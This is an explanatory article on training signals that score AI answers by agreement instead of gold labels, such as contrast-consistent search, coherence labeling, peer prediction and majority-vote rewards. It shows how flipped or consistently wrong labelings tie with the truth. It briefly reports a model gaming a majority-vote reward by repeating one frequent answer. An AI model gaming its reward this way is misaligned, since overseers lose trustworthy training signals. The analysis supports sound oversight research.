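# Consistent but relabeled answers: how training signals based on agreement can reward systematically wrong labels

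## What agreement-based signals are and how wrong answers can satisfy them

An agreement-based signal is a score, used to train an AI model or choose among its answers, that measures how consistent answers are with one another without checking them against known correct answers. It may count contradictions among a model's judgments, check whether repeated attempts at a question end in the same answer, or compare the reports of two different models. Researchers use such signals where correct answers are scarce or unreliable, and some of the resulting methods do well on standard tests. But a set of answers can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. For example, a model that calls every true statement false and every false statement true contradicts itself no more often than a model that labels every statement correctly.

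### Why anyone trains without correct answers

A language model predicts text, one word or part of a word at a time, from the text that comes before. A pretrained model has learned only to do this, from a very large body of writing. Developers usually train it further. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Both methods normally depend on gold labels, which are answers that a trusted source gives as correct, such as those in the answer key to a mathematics contest.

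One problem with gold labels is that they are hard to produce in large numbers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes large-scale annotation for reinforcement learning as increasingly impractical because the tasks keep growing in number and complexity. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), adds that checking a model's work takes more effort as its chains of reasoning get longer, and that near the limit of expert ability, human checkers may need a model's help to find the errors.

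People also get hard questions wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may learn to make errors the raters cannot detect. They argued that a larger model would probably not fix this, because the problem is what the training rewards.

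*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) reports an experiment with pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, in which the task was to identify the man's. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time on the test questions. A language model trained on gold labels reached about 80%, as did one trained with no outside labels. On the 48 training examples, the human labels were perfectly consistent with one another but 53.8% accurate, little better than chance. The panel was small and the task unusual, but the result shows human labels falling well below what a model can already do.

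Agreement, by contrast, is available for any question a model can attempt. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mid-sized mathematics model, on the problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, without the answer key. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. They could measure this gain because they had an answer key, which they used only for evaluation. But the approach is meant for problems that have no key. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that a method can then fail without anyone noticing until the failure does serious damage.

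### Four families of signals

Activation probes use a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find the weights without labels. CCS writes out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", to form a contrast pair. It then looks for a weighted sum that gives the two versions opposite and confident scores. The hope is that few things inside a model other than truth behave this way.

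Internal coherence maximization (ICM), a coherence-based labeling method from Wen and colleagues, works with text. It starts from unlabeled statements and searches for a set of true/false labels with mutual predictability, meaning that a pretrained model should be able to predict any one label from all the others. The search also repairs simple contradictions. The resulting labels can be used as training data for fine-tuning.

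Paying people for matching reports is an idea from economics, called peer prediction, that predates language models. Suppose a website wants to know whether a restaurant was noisy, or a large online course has students grade each other's essays. Nobody can check each report, so the scheme pays a person according to how well their report matches or predicts what others report. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) works out when such payments favor honesty. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models. There, an answer scores well if reading it helps another model, possibly a much weaker one, predict a third model's answer.

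Majority-vote rewards are the simplest of the four. The model answers the same question many times (64 in the main experiments of Zuo and colleagues), and the most frequent final answer replaces the gold label. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards as it would use rewards based on an answer key.

### Four statements and several ways to label them

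Wen and colleagues illustrate their method with four short statements that form two pairs of opposites. The table gives the correct labels and three other sets of labels. A contradiction here means that both statements in a pair have the same label.

| Statement | Correct | Flipped | Alphabetical | All "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True | False | True |
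| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False | True | True |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True | True | True |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True | False | False | True |
| Contradictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The flipped column swaps "true" and "false" everywhere, so every label in it is wrong. Like the correct column, it has no contradictions. A score that only counts contradictions gives both columns the same value, so optimizing that score will not move a system from one to the other.

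The alphabetical column comes from an arbitrary rule that labels a statement "true" if the first thing it names comes before the second alphabetically. This rule never contradicts itself either, though it labels the pair about lying correctly and the pair about code incorrectly. Each pair can be labeled in two ways without contradiction, regardless of how the other pairs are labeled, so two pairs allow four contradiction-free labelings and twenty pairs allow more than a million. Only one labeling is entirely correct however many pairs there are, so collecting more pairs of the same kind only increases the number of wrong labelings that contain no contradictions.

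### Four ways to agree and be wrong

The wrong columns of the table are small versions of failures that occur in real systems. Another failure appears only when answers are repeated. A relabeling can score exactly the same as the truth. The other failures are mostly other wrong solutions that happen to score well, sometimes better than the truth.

#### Relabeling

A relabeling replaces each answer with another according to one fixed rule. With two labels, the only relabeling that changes anything and keeps the labels distinct is the flip, which swaps the two labels. If a relabeling leaves the score unchanged for every possible set of answers, it is a symmetry of the signal.

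Three of the four families have a form of this symmetry. Burns and colleagues state that the CCS objective does not determine which side of the probe means "Yes"; in their evaluations they tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, which requires gold labels. Majority-vote rewards depend only on which attempts match, so renaming every attempt's answer by the same one-to-one rule leaves the rewards unchanged. In peer prediction, Shnayder and colleagues call reporting under a one-to-one renaming a permutation strategy. Even their strictest standard of truthfulness, which requires honest reporting to beat every other behavior, allows a tie when both parties use the same permutation. They doubt that this matters in practice, since it takes coordination and brings no extra reward. That is a fair point about strangers filling in surveys, but it is less reassuring for copies of one model,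 which share habits without coordinating.

ICM is the partial exception. Its contradiction count is the same for a labeling and its flip, but it also uses mutual predictability, which relies on a pretrained model's learned associations with words like "true" and "harmless". In the four-statement example, Wen and colleagues expect the model to assign the correct labels a higher probability than the flipped ones. Pretraining, rather than the consistency of the labels, would then break the tie.

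#### Labels that follow a different property

Answers can be consistent because they track a real feature other than the one the question asked about. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews. Label-free probes that had previously sorted the reviews by sentiment fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. Many of them sorted the prompts by the random word instead, some with 100% accuracy. Canavan and colleagues found the same problem with a more natural distraction. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Shnayder and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Gao and others, describe a similar problem in peer prediction,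 where the parties may coordinate on an unintended cue, as graders would if they all scored essays by length.

Whether this is an exact tie depends on how much freedom the system has. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes/no property of the questions, some assignment of scores follows that property and achieves the best possible value of the CCS objective, so sentiment and "Banana" tie in theory. But the proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such assignment, or that training would find it. In a trained system, a different property is best thought of as a competing high-scoring solution, and the most salient property, meaning the one that stands out most in the model's activations or predictions, tends to win.

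Relabeled answers are much easier to correct than the alphabetical column. If someone knows that the labels are either all correct or all flipped, they need only one trusted answer to tell which. Flipping the alphabetical column only produces another column that is 50% accurate.

#### Collapse to one constant answer

A system can also agree with itself by giving the same answer to every question. Unlike a symmetry, this changes the score, often raising it. *JURY-RL* (2026) notes that a model trained with a majority-vote reward can maximize agreement by repeatedly putting the same frequent symbol in the answer box. In peer prediction, Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jurca and Faltings for the simplest setting, with two people, one task and two possible observations. It shows that any payment scheme that uses only the reports and makes honesty stable also has a stable outcome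 in which the reports carry no information and participants earn more than they would if everyone were honest.

Designers usually add a term to prevent this failure. CCS includes a confidence term because a probe that scored every statement 0.5 would otherwise be perfectly consistent. ICM includes a contradiction check because identical labels are easy to predict from one another. When Wen and colleagues removed the check, the search almost always collapsed on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses to compare for quality, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The wording of such a check also matters. In the table, labeling every statement "true" produces two contradictions. A weaker rule, that opposite statements may not both be true, would reject that labeling but allow every statement to be labeled "false".

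#### Shared error on particular questions

The last failure affects only a minority of questions, where several samples or several models give the same wrong answer and the signal rewards their agreement as if the answer were correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with two possible answers and enough samples, the majority is right on questions the model answers correctly more than half the time and wrong on those it answers correctly less than half the time. Twelve out of sixteen votes for a wrong answer earn the same reward as twelve for the right answer, and fifteen for a wrong answer earn more. These shared errors are not a relabeling, because no single rule turns the correct answers into them.

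Training can then reinforce this error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the wrong majority answer becomes the label, so correct attempts get no reward and the wrong answer gets more votes in the next round. Its measurements also show that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so the risk is greatest on the hard questions for which people wanted a label-free method.

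Shared errors do much more harm when they also follow a pattern from one question to the next. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested this on mathematics problems by corrupting about a fifth of the correct/incorrect rewards, either at random or by a rule that reversed the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses. They compared the direction of the resulting training update with the direction under gold labels, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The score stayed at about 1 with random corruption but fell to 0.29 with the rule. When the rule corrupted a little under a third of the rewards, the score was negative, which means that training pushed somewhat away from the right answers. The errors that majority voting actually made in their experiments looked like the random kind, which they say is why the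 method works as well as it does. They expect it to fail where many questions invite the same misconception.

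## How to find the relabelings a signal cannot detect

A designer can find these relabelings on paper, before training anything, by writing the score as a formula, applying a candidate relabeling to every answer, and checking whether the score changes.

### The symmetry test

Suppose a task has N statements. A labeling y is a list of N labels, and the signal is a function S that turns any such list into a number. Write π(y) for the list that results from applying a relabeling π to every label in y. In this notation, π is a symmetry of the signal if

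S(π(y)) = S(y) for every labeling y.

In the four-statement example, flipping every label never changes the contradiction count, because two labels are the same exactly when their opposites are the same.

A relabeling that changes the scores of some labelings can still leave the correct labeling's score unchanged. Suppose the designer expects most statements to be false and adds a small bonus for each "false" label. The flip is then no longer a symmetry, because it turns a labeling with ten "false" labels out of forty into one with thirty, which earns a larger bonus. But if the data consist of opposite pairs, every labeling without contradictions has as many "false" labels as "true" ones, so the correct labeling and its flip still tie. The designer should therefore also compare the scores before and after relabeling for the labelings that could be correct. If those scores tie, the signal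 can't distinguish the correct labeling from the relabeled one, even if scores differ for other labelings.

If the score exists only as code, the designer can generate labelings and compare each one's score before and after the relabeling. A single difference shows that the relabeling is not an exact symmetry. Nearly all random labelings contain many contradictions, so the comparison has to include labelings that already score well.

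### Three common constraints

*Exactly one of two answers is true.* As with the pairs of opposite statements, this constraint leaves two ways to label each question, so N questions allow 2^N labelings.

If the system must treat all questions alike, so that an answer's label depends only on whether the answer is correct, only four rules are possible: keep the correct labels, flip them, call everything "true", or call everything "false". The constraint excludes the last two, leaving the correct labeling and its flip, however many questions there are.

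A linear probe comes close to this situation because it applies the same weights to every question. It can also respond to properties other than correctness, so in practice more than two labelings may satisfy the constraint. These come in pairs of opposite labelings, because reversing the sign of a probe's weights reverses all its labels. The constraint therefore can never narrow the choice to one.

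*Two different answers cannot both be true.* Wen and colleagues use this constraint for TruthfulQA and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Suppose a model proposes 12, 15 and 20 as answers to one problem, and 12 is correct.

| Labeling | 12 | 15 | 20 | Obeys the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | False | False | Yes |
| Flipped | False | True | True | No |
| Wrong answer chosen | False | True | False | Yes |
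| No answer chosen | False | False | False | Yes |

Here the flip changes the score when there are at least three different answers, because it labels more than one of them "true". With m different answers, one of them correct, the flipped labeling contains (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 forbidden pairs, which is one pair for three answers, six for five, and none for two. If eight sampled solutions all end in 12 or 15, the flip creates no forbidden pairs, because there are only two different answers.

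The constraint works because at most one answer can be labeled "true", while more than one can be labeled "false". If the designer had swapped the two words in the constraint, the flipped labeling would have passed and the correct one would have failed, so the information about which label is which comes from the designer. The constraint also does not rule out the labelings in the last two rows of the table, which are wrong but not flipped.

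*"A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A".* Wen and colleagues use this constraint for comparing chatbot responses and for the task with pairs of blog posts. It requires one statement to be true and the other false. This still holds after the flip swaps the two labels, so the constraint cannot detect the flip.

Checking whether comparisons form a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, also cannot detect a model that reverses every preference. Three comparisons among three responses have eight possible outcomes, of which six are rankings and two are circles. Reversing a ranking produces another ranking, so a model that prefers the worst response every time can be perfectly consistent over any number of comparisons.

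### A general test for true/false logic

Many constraints require the label of one statement to equal some function f of the labels of others. For example, the label of "It is not raining" must be the negation of the label of "It is raining". If every label flips, the constraint still holds as long as f has this property:

f(not x₁, …, not xₙ) = not f(x₁, …, xₙ).

Logicians call such a function self-dual. You can test a function by writing out its truth table and comparing each row with the row in which every input has the opposite value. The function is self-dual if the outputs are opposite in every such pair. In the table below, 1 means true and 0 means false, and "majority" is true if at least two of its three inputs are true.

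| Function | Inputs | Output | Opposite inputs | Output | Outputs opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Majority | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Majority | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Majority | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Majority | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| And | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| And | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | No |

"Not" and "majority" are self-dual, but "and" is not. Any combination of self-dual functions is also self-dual, because flipping the inputs flips every intermediate result, including the final one. Constraints built only from negations and majorities therefore cannot detect that every label has been flipped, however many or complicated they are.

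Of the sixteen true/false functions of two inputs, only four are self-dual, meaning that flipping both inputs always flips the output, and each of those four ignores one of its inputs. So any constraint that makes one statement depend on two others can detect a flip for at least some labels. Suppose it is warm but not raining. "It is warm" is true, while "It is raining" and "It is warm and raining" are false. Flipping all three labels makes the combined statement true and one of its parts false, which is a contradiction. But if it is both warm and raining, all three statements are true, and the flip makes them all false, which is consistent. Conjunctions detect a flip only when one part is true and the other is false, so a dataset needs enough of those cases.

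Statements of the form "Exactly one of A and B is true" are better for detecting a flip. Flipping every label doesn't change whether A and B have different labels, but it reverses the label of the statement about them, so it always produces a contradiction.

The test also works for probabilities, where the flip replaces each probability p with 1 − p, and there it can give a surprising answer. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, propose extending the CCS objective with the laws of probability for related statements. One of the laws they mention is

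P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) = P(warm or rainy).

This equation cannot detect a flip, even though it contains both "and" and "or". If the four probabilities are 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, the flipped values are 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, which still satisfy the equation because 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.2. Another of Hess and Levine's examples does detect a flip. The probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy". The values 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 meet this requirement, but the flipped values do not, because 0.7 + 0.9 does not equal 0.6. Hess and Levine's full measure of incoherence covers all such laws together, so it can detect a flip, but a designer who used only the first equation could not.

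### Exchanging "and" with "or"

The argument about conjunctions assumed that "and" keeps its meaning while the labels change. If "and" can change too, the symmetry comes back. In the weather example, the flipped labels are false for "It is warm", true for "It is raining" and true for "It is warm and raining". These labels contradict each other under the usual meaning of "and", but they are consistent if "and" means "or", since a statement with "or" needs only one true part.

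This is one of De Morgan's laws, which says that "not (not x and not y)" is the same as "x or y". More generally, every logical function f has a dual, which negates all the inputs, applies f, and negates the output. If we flip every label and replace every function with its dual, all constraints that held before still hold. For the three answers to the mathematics problem, "at most one is true" becomes "at most one is false". Self-dual functions don't need replacing because they are their own duals.

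Logical structure alone therefore never determines which label means "true". Something outside the labels has to fix the meaning of at least one word. In an ordinary training setup, the program that checks the constraints does this. Its code allows a statement made with "and" to be true only if both parts are, and training does not change that code. A model with flipped labels could pass this check only by treating sentences containing "and" as though they contained "or", which is unlikely for a model trained on a great deal of English. The protection is weaker if the model being trained also judges whether its answers are consistent, because its labels and its standard of consistency could then change together.

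### Putnam's permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a more general argument of this kind about language. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, explains it by imagining all the objects in the world laid out with labels. Some labels, such as "Ajax", name single objects, and others, such as "is a cat", apply to groups. Someone then shuffles the objects and leaves the labels where they are, so "Ajax" names a different object and "is a cat" covers a different group. The object now labeled "Ajax" is in the group now labeled "is a cat" exactly when the original Ajax was in the original group, so every sentence that was true before is still true. Even a complete list of the true sentences would therefore not determine what the words refer to.

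Putnam's shuffle changes what sentences are about without changing which ones are true, whereas a flip changes which statements count as true but preserves the relations among them. In both cases a consistent system fits more than one interpretation, and adding sentences does not narrow the interpretations to one, because the new sentences can be reinterpreted along with the old ones.

An obvious objection is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to say "cat". Putnam answered that this is "just more theory", because a shuffled interpretation can also make the sentence about causes true by changing what "cause" means. The main reply, from the philosophers David Lewis and Michael Devitt, is that an interpretation can make a description of a constraint true without satisfying the constraint itself. If a causal connection fixes the reference of "cat", it does so whether or not anyone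 describes it, and reinterpreting the description doesn't change the connection.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), most philosophers seem to accept this reply, though more recent versions of Putnam's argument try to get around it. Button stresses that Putnam, who did not believe that words lack definite reference, used that absurd conclusion to argue against a particular view of how language relates to the world.

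Lewis and Devitt's distinction has practical consequences for designing a training signal. A constraint in the checking program or a trusted person who looks at an answer affects the score, but a sentence in the training data such as "The label 'true' means that a statement is correct" is only another statement for the system to label.

### More than two labels

A set of k labels has k! one-to-one relabelings, counting the one that changes nothing. True/false questions have 2, multiple-choice questions with four options have 24, and ten digits have 3,628,800. A score that depends only on which answers match stays the same under all of them. Statistical models that estimate annotators' accuracy without gold labels have the same ambiguity.

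When there are more than two labels, a relabeling can leave many answers correct. If someone swaps two of ten equally common labels, accuracy is still 80%. Good accuracy on a small sample therefore does not rule out a relabeling, and a designer should check accuracy separately for each label.

To show that a score has all k! relabelings as symmetries, it is enough to check the exchanges of two labels, because any relabeling is a series of such exchanges. But a score can change under every exchange and still have other relabelings as symmetries. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with the labels 0, 1 and 2, where each label must be followed by the next and 2 by 0. The sequence 0, 1, 2 obeys this rule, and exchanging any two labels breaks it. Shifting every label by one gives 1, 2, 0, which also obeys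 the rule, as does 2, 0, 1. Similarly, if the only constraint on the days of the week is that they follow one another in the usual order, none of the 21 exchanges of two days satisfies it, but seven of the 5,040 relabelings do, including the one that changes nothing.

Ties can also arise without symmetries. Takemura and colleagues point out that a relabeling may turn one particular solution into another without doing so for every solution. Finding no symmetries therefore doesn't prove that the correct labeling is the only one with the best score.

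### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI have studied these relabelings in the most detail. Their systems combine a neural network, which recognizes concepts in an input such as an image, with a logical rule that computes the answer from those concepts. Training usually supplies gold labels for the final answer but not for the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where such a system gives accurate answers that obey the rule but gets the concepts wrong.

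One of their examples has only two training items. An image of a 4 next to a 5 has the gold label 9, and a 3 next to a 2 has the gold label 5. The network is supposed to learn to read the individual digits with these sums as its only labels. If it reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, it gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

Sixty readings fit the two sums if the network may read different digits as the same, because ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5. The right additional sums rule out wrong readings. Adding 4 + 3 = 7 links the two original sums and leaves six readings. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 as well leaves only the correct one, because the network must then read 2 as 2, which determines the other digits.

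*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) states the general condition compactly. If c is a list of concepts and β is the rule that computes the answer, a relabeling α produces a shortcut when

β(α(c)) = β(c).

The number of possible shortcuts is the number of relabelings, other than the one that changes nothing, that satisfy this equation for every combination of concepts in the training data. Suppose the rule takes two binary digits and reports whether they differ. Two of the four combinations give "same" and two give "different". If the network may replace whole combinations, each of the four can become either of the two that keep its answer, which makes sixteen relabelings. If it must read each digit separately and by the same rule, only two remain, the correct reading and the one that exchanges 0 and 1. A common rule likewise removed most relabelings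 of the pairs of answers, but not the flip.

This example also shows why the symmetry test has to account for which labels can change in a given system. A constraint of the form "exactly one is true" detects every flip when its own label flips along with the others. Here the answer has a gold label, which stays fixed when the labels of the two digits flip, so the constraint detects nothing. Gold labels for one part of a system do not always determine the labels in another.

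Marconato and colleagues review a proof that more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem. If different concepts lead to the same answer, some incorrect networks fit the data as well as the correct one, even with unlimited data. Their main example is a self-driving car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two always stops when it should, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) notes that this confusion can occur even when the training set covers every possible case. The error matters once the rule changes, such as when the same network is used in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance may then drive on when there are people in the road.

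Takemura and colleagues automated the search for shortcuts. Their program first checks that the intended reading obeys the rules, then excludes it and looks for any other reading that does. The table shows its results on eight standard benchmarks. The first four use handwritten digits, the next two are visual logic puzzles, and the last two concern driving. The program stopped counting at 10,000.

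| Benchmark | Shortcuts if concepts may share a label | Shortcuts if each label has one concept |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The only shortcut in MNIST-XOR, the task with two binary digits, is to swap 0 and 1. Requiring a different label for each concept removed all shortcuts from two benchmarks but left thousands in others. The counts for the last four benchmarks may be higher than they would be in real training, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight constructed samples for each, and a full dataset might rule out more readings.

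Each search took about half a second or less, but such speed is not guaranteed in general. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of rules has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Counting the shortcuts is harder still. They also studied how many questions, each asking for one concept's gold label, are needed to identify the right reading. If M readings fit the rules and there are r possible labels, the minimum is at least log M / log r, rounded up. For example, four digits that must form two pairs, each with a sum of 3, allow eight one-to-one readings, and two well-chosen questions are enough to find the right one. The driving tasks were much harder to repair. On BDD-OIA, their repair method had to fix all 21 concepts, and on SDD-OIA it failed to remove the shortcuts in 100 rounds.

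When several readings fit equally well and no further labels are available, *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* recommends spreading confidence evenly over them. Many existing systems cannot do this because they predict each concept independently. They settle on one reading without evidence for it, so their confident concept labels may be arbitrary.

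## Reading truth from activations: contrast pairs and the undetermined sign

Contrast-consistent search is easy to examine with the symmetry test because its training signal consists of two short formulas. Burns and colleagues introduced it to find out what a language model represents as true, even when the text it produces is false. They gave the example of models trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players can gain by lying. Such a model might learn to write convincing lies while its activations still differ between lies and true statements.

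### How CCS works

For the question "Are cats mammals?", the contrast pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". CCS runs both texts through the language model and, for each one, keeps the activations from one layer at the end of the text, which form a long list of numbers.

The two lists differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. CCS uses the second difference, so it tries to remove the first. It averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one of the numbers is 5 for a "Yes" text and −5 for a "No" text, with 1 added if the text is true and subtracted if it is false. If half the questions have the answer "Yes", the two averages are 5 and −5, and the subtraction leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every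 false one. Without this step, a probe could be perfectly consistent by giving every "Yes" text a high score and every "No" text a low one, which would make it answer "Yes" to every question.

The example relies on an even mix of answers. If the correct answer were always "Yes", the number would be 6 for every "Yes" text and −6 for every "No" text, and the subtraction would also remove the information about truth. Canavan and colleagues varied the proportion of correct answers in a set of proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. As they expected, CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct than when the set was balanced. When all the solutions were incorrect, they were surprised to find that it did about as well as on a balanced set, or better.

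The probe then computes a weighted sum, w·a + b, where a is the list of centered activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns this sum into a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 2.2 becomes about 0.9, and a sum of −2.2 becomes about 0.1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model.

Write p(Yes) and p(No) for the scores of the two texts in a pair. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has two terms:

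consistency loss = (p(Yes) + p(No) − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p(Yes), p(No))²

The consistency loss is zero when the scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of two opposite statements should. The confidence loss is small when at least one score is close to 0. CCS adds the two losses and averages the sum over all pairs. It answers "Yes" to a question if the average of p(Yes) and 1 − p(No) is above 0.5.

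| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | Undecided |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |

### Why the loss does not determine the sign

The first two rows contain the same scores in opposite order. A sum and a minimum don't depend on order, so the loss is 0.01 in both rows, but the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Likewise, if a set of scores answers every question in a dataset correctly, swapping the two scores in every pair makes every answer wrong and leaves the loss unchanged.

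A linear probe can make this exchange if the centered activations of each pair are opposite, so that a(No) = −a(Yes). Reversing the sign of every weight while keeping b changes the sum for the "Yes" text from w·a(Yes) + b to −w·a(Yes) + b. This equals w·a(No) + b, the original sum for the "No" text. The two texts therefore exchange scores, and the loss stays the same.

Real activations are not exact opposites, because both texts contain the same question, but the loss depends on them only through the weighted sums w·a(Yes) and w·a(No), so only these sums need to be opposite. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) shows that the consistency loss is minimized exactly when they are, if the probe has no constant b. Including b makes no difference in the ideal case. If the scores of every training pair add up to 1, then w·a(Yes) + w·a(No) = −2b for every pair.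 The centered activations average to zero over the training set, so the left side also averages to zero, and b must be 0. As a probe approaches perfect consistency, the difference between its loss and that of its reversal approaches zero.

Replacing every score p by 1 − p is the same operation, and so an exact symmetry, only if the scores in each pair add up to 1. The replacement never changes the consistency loss, but it can change the confidence loss. In the last two rows of the table, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.2 and 0.9, and the total loss rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

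That difference doesn't help to find the truth, because exchanging 0.8 and 0.1 also changes the answer to "No" and leaves the loss at 0.02. The last row has a higher loss only because the confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Schouten and Bloem use a symmetric version of the term, which squares the smallest of p(Yes), p(No), 1 − p(Yes) and 1 − p(No). With this version, both rows have a loss of 0.02, and replacing each p by 1 − p never changes the loss.

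The reversed probe gives the opposite answers even when its loss is slightly different. CCS answers "Yes" whenever p(Yes) is greater than p(No), which happens whenever w·(a(Yes) − a(No)) is positive, as *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out. The constant b cancels, so reversing w reverses every answer and turns a probe with 85% accuracy into one with 15%.

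Better optimization does not remove the ambiguity. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets, and on some datasets accuracy depended heavily on the starting point. They also found that the confidence term does more than prevent scores of 0.5. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 87% to 60% without the confidence term, but only to 81% without the consistency term. They attribute this to the confidence term steering the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. In directions where activations hardly vary, all scores are near 0.5 and so are trivially consistent.

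One alternative to CCS replaces its loss with a ratio and looks for a direction along which the sum of a pair's two activations varies little compared with the activations themselves. This is an eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve directly without a random starting point, and the method's accuracy is similar to that of CCS. But reversing the direction changes neither quantity in the ratio, so the method can't determine which end means "true".

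### How evaluations choose the sign

Like Burns and colleagues, Wen and colleagues reported the more accurate of the two readings when they compared CCS with ICM. They also reported the best result across the model's layers. Canavan and colleagues chose the direction with the higher AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If the true items score 0.9 and 0.4 and the false items 0.6 and 0.1, the true item scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Reversing the order of the scores gives an AUROC of 0.25.

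Choosing the sign with gold labels is reasonable for measuring how much information about truth a direction carries. But the result does not show how well CCS would work for someone without labels. If they chose the sign by coin toss, their expected accuracy would be 50% with any probe, because reversing a probe with accuracy A gives accuracy 1 − A.

Choosing the better sign also raises the score of a probe that knows nothing. Random guesses on a small test set rarely score exactly 50%, and taking the better of the two readings turns every result below 50% into one above it. For n items, half of them true, the expected result is approximately

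50% + 40%/√n.

| Test items | Expected accuracy of random guesses with the better sign |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 400 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 51% |

Most of the test sets in Burns and colleagues' experiments had 400 items, so the appropriate chance level is about 52%. Choosing the best layer raises it further. If ten layers each produced independent random guesses on 933 balanced items, the best layer with its better sign would score about 53% on average. Wen and colleagues report the same accuracy for CCS on Alpaca, where the test set had 933 items. Neighboring layers are not independent, which makes the effect smaller, but large models have many more than ten layers.

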